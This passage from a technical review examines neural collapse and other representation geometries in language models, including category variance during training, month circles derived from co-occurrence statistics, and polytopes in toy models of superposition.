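Σ_c ‖w_c‖² = Σ_k |S_k| ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ_c ‖δ_c‖².

Here |S_k| is the number of different tokens in category k, w̄_k is the category's average row, and δ_c is the remainder for token c. Weight decay therefore penalizes a category's average row in proportion to how many different tokens the category contains. How often those tokens occur affects the loss but not this penalty.

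When one category has 10 token types and another has 1,000, the loss between them depends only on the difference between their average rows. If x is the smaller category's share of this difference, minimizing 10x² + 1000(1 − x)² gives x ≈ 0.99, so the smaller category's row is 100 times as long as the other. Abrahao proves that for two categories, the lengths are inversely proportional to the numbers of token types. For more categories, he proves a generalization of SELI in the limit of vanishing penalties, although he adapts one step from the SELI proof instead of rederiving it.

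These results assume that the choice of token within a category does not depend on context, which Abrahao acknowledges is false in trained models. The results also assume a squared penalty, which AdamW does not minimize, so the predicted ordering may not follow from how these models were trained.

Across four models, larger categories did tend to have shorter average rows, in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and number of categories. But averaging alone could produce this pattern, because the average of many vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few, even if the groups are random. Averaging the rows in random groups of the same sizes would test this explanation. The preprint doesn't make this comparison for the classifier rows. It makes a similar one for the features, where random groups matched for token frequency reproduce about 70% of a related pattern.

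### Category structure rises, falls and partly returns

Abrahao also measured the variance shares at successive checkpoints. In Pythia, the share between categories starts at about 3%, rises sharply between training steps 32 and 64, and peaks at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. It then falls to around 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six sizes he tested, it later rises again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, for example from 6.5% to 11.4% in the 160-million-parameter model. The 6.9-billion model recovers only slightly, and the 1-billion model continues to decline overall.

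He then set four criteria in advance for OLMo-2-1B, another language model with public checkpoints. The model met three, including the partial return. The category share rose from 0.2% at the start to 20.1% after 1 billion tokens of training, fell to 8.3% after 21 billion, and recovered to 12.4% after 1.3 trillion. By 4 trillion it had fallen to 10.8%, reversing part of the recovery.

The method may exaggerate the late recovery. Abrahao defines the categories by clustering the final checkpoint's class means, so they fit late checkpoints better than early ones. In OLMo-2, however, grammatical categories that do not depend on the model showed the same rise, fall and partial return, with shares of 12.8%, 5.0% and 8.4%, so clustering alone cannot explain the recovery there.

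In the synthetic languages of Zhao and colleagues, the semantic pattern also appeared early, but then it declined and did not return. Abrahao presents his result as a disagreement with theirs, but a direct comparison is difficult because the models trained on synthetic languages saw the same examples thousands of times. As the semantic pattern weakened, the features moved toward collapse in the synthetic languages but away from it in OLMo-2, where the within-token share rose from 72.5% at the category peak to 80.3%.

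Early Pythia checkpoints also show what researchers call representation collapse. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the features at successive positions of generated text become nearly parallel within a few training steps, with average cosines above 0.9. This is different from neural collapse, which would require similarity between contexts with the same next token.

### Unfinished collapse or stored context?

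Abrahao argues that the within-token variance stores information about the context that the model needs for its predictions. The variance could instead mean that collapse is unfinished and that larger models or more training would remove it, but two of his observations count against this. The within-token share does not fall consistently with model size, and it rises again during training while predictions continue to improve.

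His evidence for stored context is strongest for token identity. In four models, he estimated how much context affects the choice within each category. Token means were more widely spread in categories where context mattered more, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. With grammatical categories, estimates from one model also predicted the spread in another, for every pair of models, so the correlation is not just a restatement of one model's geometry.

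But token identity accounts for only 4% to 13% of the variance. The rest is within-token variance, which showed no such relationship. Abrahao suggests that it also stores context for the rest of the prediction, which is plausible, but these correlations don't test it. He also reports that the floor held for all 286 token pairs he checked, but this adds no evidence because the inequality is a theorem that holds for any model with a softmax output.

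Abrahao concludes that the data seem to set the shares, but an experiment with a modified transformer suggests that the architecture matters too. An ordinary attention head adds a weighted average of other positions' features to each position's own. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, replaced some or all of these heads with ones that add the difference between a position's features and that average. Such a head can pull the features of related positions together if it learns a negative sign.

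They trained models of 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters with and without the change, using the same recipe. In the largest model, the within-token share fell as they replaced more heads, and replacing all of them lowered the validation loss from 0.685 to 0.679 bits per byte. The within-token share therefore depends on more than the data, and some of the variance in an ordinary transformer seems unnecessary for good predictions. The experiment does not show that tighter classes caused the improvement, because the new heads may have helped in other ways.

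Stored context better explains why most of the variance remains, mainly because uncertain next tokens make much of it unavoidable. No one yet knows how much variance a model could lose without predicting worse.

### Classifiers built on language models

Fine-tuning a language model to sort texts into a few classes removes most of the obstacles. There are far fewer classes than feature dimensions, each text has one label, and the classes can be equal in size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied two such classifiers based on BERT. One labels online comments as toxic or not. The other classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and its three classes are balanced.

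They wanted to know whether collapse explains why retraining only the last layer on new data helps with rare groups of examples. To measure collapse, they estimated the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ without storing the full matrix. If z is a vector of random signs, the average of zᵀAz equals the trace of A, because the off-diagonal terms average to zero. A modest number of random vectors therefore gives a usable estimate.

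Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of NC1 within the usual number of epochs, and concluded that collapse either does not occur or occurs later. They got the same result when they fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on two image datasets, so it is not specific to language. Short training is a likely reason, since neural collapse is defined for the terminal phase of training. Fine-tuning the balanced three-class model for much longer would test this and show whether NC2 and NC3 appear.

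## Which other representation geometries have been derived from training?

Neural collapse is weak in language models, but researchers have found other regular shapes in their representations, such as circles for the months and curves for the years. Most of these shapes initially had no explanation, but by 2026 theorists had derived some of them from the statistics of text, which makes neural collapse look less exceptional.

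### Shapes found by measurement

Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, and historical years as open curves with small ripples. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that a linear function of a model's activations (the vectors it computes at its intermediate layers) can recover the date of an event or the coordinates of a place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, cite a 2019 result by Saxe and colleagues as a partial precedent for deriving such a shape. Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network trained on synthetic data from a periodic lattice has a circular hidden representation.

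Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such shapes affect what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations over all questions with the same answer. The averages formed loops for weekdays and months, and open curves for letters and ages. Moving an activation along the weekday loop shifted the model's answer steadily from one day to the next, but moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbors. They cite earlier work that uses the training text to explain such shapes.

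A third shape, found in a language model, has not yet been derived from training. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. These averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses the curve.

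Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples in such curves by assuming that each count's representation should be similar to those of neighboring counts and perpendicular to those of distant counts. This is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions, but the best approximation in only a few dimensions has ripples. Their argument resembles the one about an ideal designer in the first paper on neural collapse. It shows that the shape solves a reasonable problem well, but the desired similarities are assumed, not derived from the training loss.

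### What a word embedding learns

The derivations for months and years start from a much simpler model, a word embedding, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context. The best-known method, word2vec, trains these vectors to have a large inner product when their words often appear near each other.

Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text, and P_i the frequency of word i. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplify the word2vec loss in two ways. They keep only terms up to second order in the inner products, and they weight the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Up to constants, the loss is then

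‖WWᵀ − M‖², with M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where W has one row per word. An entry of M is zero if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they do so twice as often. The best W with d columns uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as long as these eigenvalues are not negative.

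The unconstrained features model with squared error poses almost the same problem, since the product WH has to match the label matrix Y. For word embeddings, the target matrix comes from the text instead.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues (2026) also assume that, in the text, the ratio P_ij/(P_i P_j) for any two months i and j depends only on the time between them, so January and March have the same ratio as June and August. They call this translation symmetry. Each row in the 12 × 12 block of M for the months is then the previous row shifted by one place.

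The eigenvectors of such a block are waves. A wave with a whole number of cycles per year keeps its form when it shifts by a month, so multiplying it by the block changes only its size. For n cycles per year there is a cosine wave and a sine wave, both with the eigenvalue

λ_n = Σ_m c_m cos(2πnm/12),

where c_m is the entry for two months that are m months apart, and the sum runs over m = 0 to 11.

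Suppose that c_m is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation, counted the shorter way around the year. Then λ_1 = 1.98, λ_2 = 0.98 and λ_3 = 0.61, and the values keep falling to 0.33 for six cycles. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole block, its two largest directions after centering place month number j at

0.575 × (cos 30°j, sin 30°j).

This is a circle with the months in order, 30 degrees apart, and it accounts for 44% of the variance among them. The next two directions account for another 22%. The months' coordinates along these directions complete two cycles per year, so in three dimensions the circle bends up and down twice, like the rim of a saddle. Faster waves like these form the ripples in the measured curves.

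If every pair of different months instead has the same entry, all the λ_n for n ≥ 1 are equal and the centered months form a simplex. The labels in balanced classification also treat all pairs of classes alike. In this sense, a simplex results when the target contains no information about which items are similar.

Years do not wrap around, so their waves do not complete a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. A sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. This explains how a linear function can recover the year, as Gurnee and Tegmark found, even though the curve is far from straight.

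### How well the assumptions hold

On English Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months closely follow an exponential decay with the interval between them. Only the entries for a month with itself deviate, and this does not affect the waves because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts all the eigenvalues equally. The years fit less closely. Their curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the symmetry breaks.

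A larger mismatch is that the simple derivation assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, while in practice about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues report that the theory still correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size. They also derive a version that allows negative eigenvalues, though its inputs are harder to estimate from text.

In another experiment, they set all co-occurrences between months to chance level. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, so the circle does not require sentences that mention two months. An embedding with enough dimensions to fit every entry of M would reproduce the altered entries, and the circle should disappear, but this one had only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. Other words also carry information about the season. "Ski", for example, is more common near "December" than near "August".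 If N words depend on the time of year, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while the deletion changes only 144 entries.

The word embeddings in these comparisons were computed from the eigenvectors of M, not by running word2vec. Their agreement with the predicted curves supports the symmetry assumption but is not evidence about training. That evidence comes from the 2025 paper, in which Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that it closely matched word2vec in its learned directions and on standard benchmarks.

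### Tests on language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts that ended in a month, a year or a US state. For months and years, they estimated the theory's parameters from Wikipedia, so the predicted curves did not depend on the model's activations. The model represented the months as a circle and the years as a curve, and both looked much like the predictions.

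The evidence for states is weaker. The parameters were chosen by eye, and Gemma's largest direction was left out because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. Years with the same last digits also had similar activations, because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token.

Even a perfect match would not show what caused the geometry. The argument about waves applies to any set of vectors whose similarity depends only on distance, whatever made them similar. Gurnee and colleagues reach nearly the same waves by assuming similarities that would be useful to the model. A circle of months in Gemma shows that its activations share the symmetry of the text, but the model could have arranged them that way because it helps it calculate with dates. Training a language model on text with altered seasonal statistics would help separate these explanations.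 The deletion experiment was a step towards this, but it used only word embeddings.

The theory also does not extend directly to the line-breaking curve. No word means "42 characters into the line", so M has no entries for it. The theory has the same limit with the curves that Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Shape of Beliefs*. When they gave Llama 3.2 long series of random numbers, its activations formed smooth curves that tracked the numbers' average and spread. The model has to compute such quantities from the prompt, while co-occurrence statistics describe fixed words.

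### The order in which training finds the directions

The eigenvectors of M describe the minimum of the loss. The 2025 paper also solves for the path under gradient flow from very small starting vectors. The variance along each eigenvector follows an S-shaped curve, from a small starting value ε up to its eigenvalue λ_k. It reaches about half its final size at time

τ_k = (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k/ε).

If the twelve months were the entire vocabulary in the example above and ε were 0.001, the direction that all months share would reach half its final size at time 2.7, the circle at 3.8 and the saddle at 7.0, so the circle would form before the ripples.

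The same S-shaped growth appears in the exact solution for deep linear networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found in 2013. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used this solution to argue that models of next-token prediction learn the largest singular directions first. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a review of solvable models, that the solution requires squared error, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The 2025 derivation for word embeddings makes no such assumption about the data.

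Nam and colleagues also sketch how neural collapse could follow from these dynamics, but they call their derivation informal and refer to papers on the unconstrained features model for the proofs.

The order of learning depends on the loss. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), changing the weighting of the squared error made a next-token prediction model learn all its singular directions at the same time. The method may also apply beyond linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a theory of ReLU networks from linear modules.

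### Polytopes in toy models

Other shapes arise when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many rarely active features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. The feature directions often formed regular polytopes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

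The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the features have weights 1 and −1, the ReLU recovers either one perfectly when it occurs alone. The network fails only when both occur, so its average squared error is 2p². If it instead stores just one feature and always outputs the mean of the other, the error is p(1 − p). Opposite directions are therefore better when p is below 1/3.

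This result depends on how the features are correlated. Two features that never occur together can have opposite directions without increasing the loss, while two that always occur together should share a direction. According to Karkada and colleagues, a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia, and nonlinear autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) arranged the months in a circle. Superposition can therefore produce the same circle as word embeddings when the features have the right correlations.

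### How the derivations compare with neural collapse

| Geometry | Highest grade | Source of the shape | Main simplification | Evidence in large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Four | Labels | Free features in most proofs | Strong in image classifiers on training data, weak in language models |
| Learning order in linear networks | Four | Correlation of inputs with targets | No nonlinear functions | Indirect |
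| Directions in word embeddings | Four | Co-occurrence of words | One vector per word, approximate loss | Close match to word2vec, itself a small model |
| Circles and curves | Two, or four with the embedding dynamics | Symmetry in co-occurrence | As for word embeddings | Visual match in a two-billion-parameter model |
| Polytopes | Two in the smallest cases | Sparse, correlated features | Synthetic inputs, one small network | Mostly toy models |
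| Line-breaking curve | None | Assumed similarities | Not applicable | Measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Neural collapse is not unusual if judged by grade alone. Linear networks had a grade-four result seven years before neural collapse was named. The dynamics of word embeddings are arguably better understood than those of collapse under cross-entropy, where the convergence proof requires special starting weights. The theory of circles also makes richer predictions, because the shapes it predicts depend on what the words mean.

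Theorems about neural collapse still come closer to real architectures than those about other geometries. Some cover deep ResNets and transformers, at least at the minimum of the loss. For circles and curves, the proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence for transformers comes from measurements.

Researchers who expect more such derivations have good evidence. In 2025, Korchinski and colleagues used the same matrix M to explain why word embeddings can complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". *How are linear representations learned?: Exact solutions to the dynamics of abstraction* appeared in July 2026. Nam and colleagues want theorists to exhaust solvable models of this kind before they turn to nonlinear functions.

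These results call for some caution because many of them solve the same problem, factoring a matrix, with different targets. This method can quickly explain a new shape if the shape comes from statistics that the theorist can write down, but it has not yet explained how a transformer forms shapes from its context. For example, Karkada and colleagues show that in Gemma the activation for "May" lies off the circle of months when the word stands alone, because it is also a verb, but moves toward its place from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. They also list the geometry of hierarchical concepts as unexplained.

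Neural collapse is therefore no longer a rare example of a geometry derived from training, unless we count only proofs about full nonlinear networks. Those proofs are still rare, and the ones for neural collapse are incomplete.
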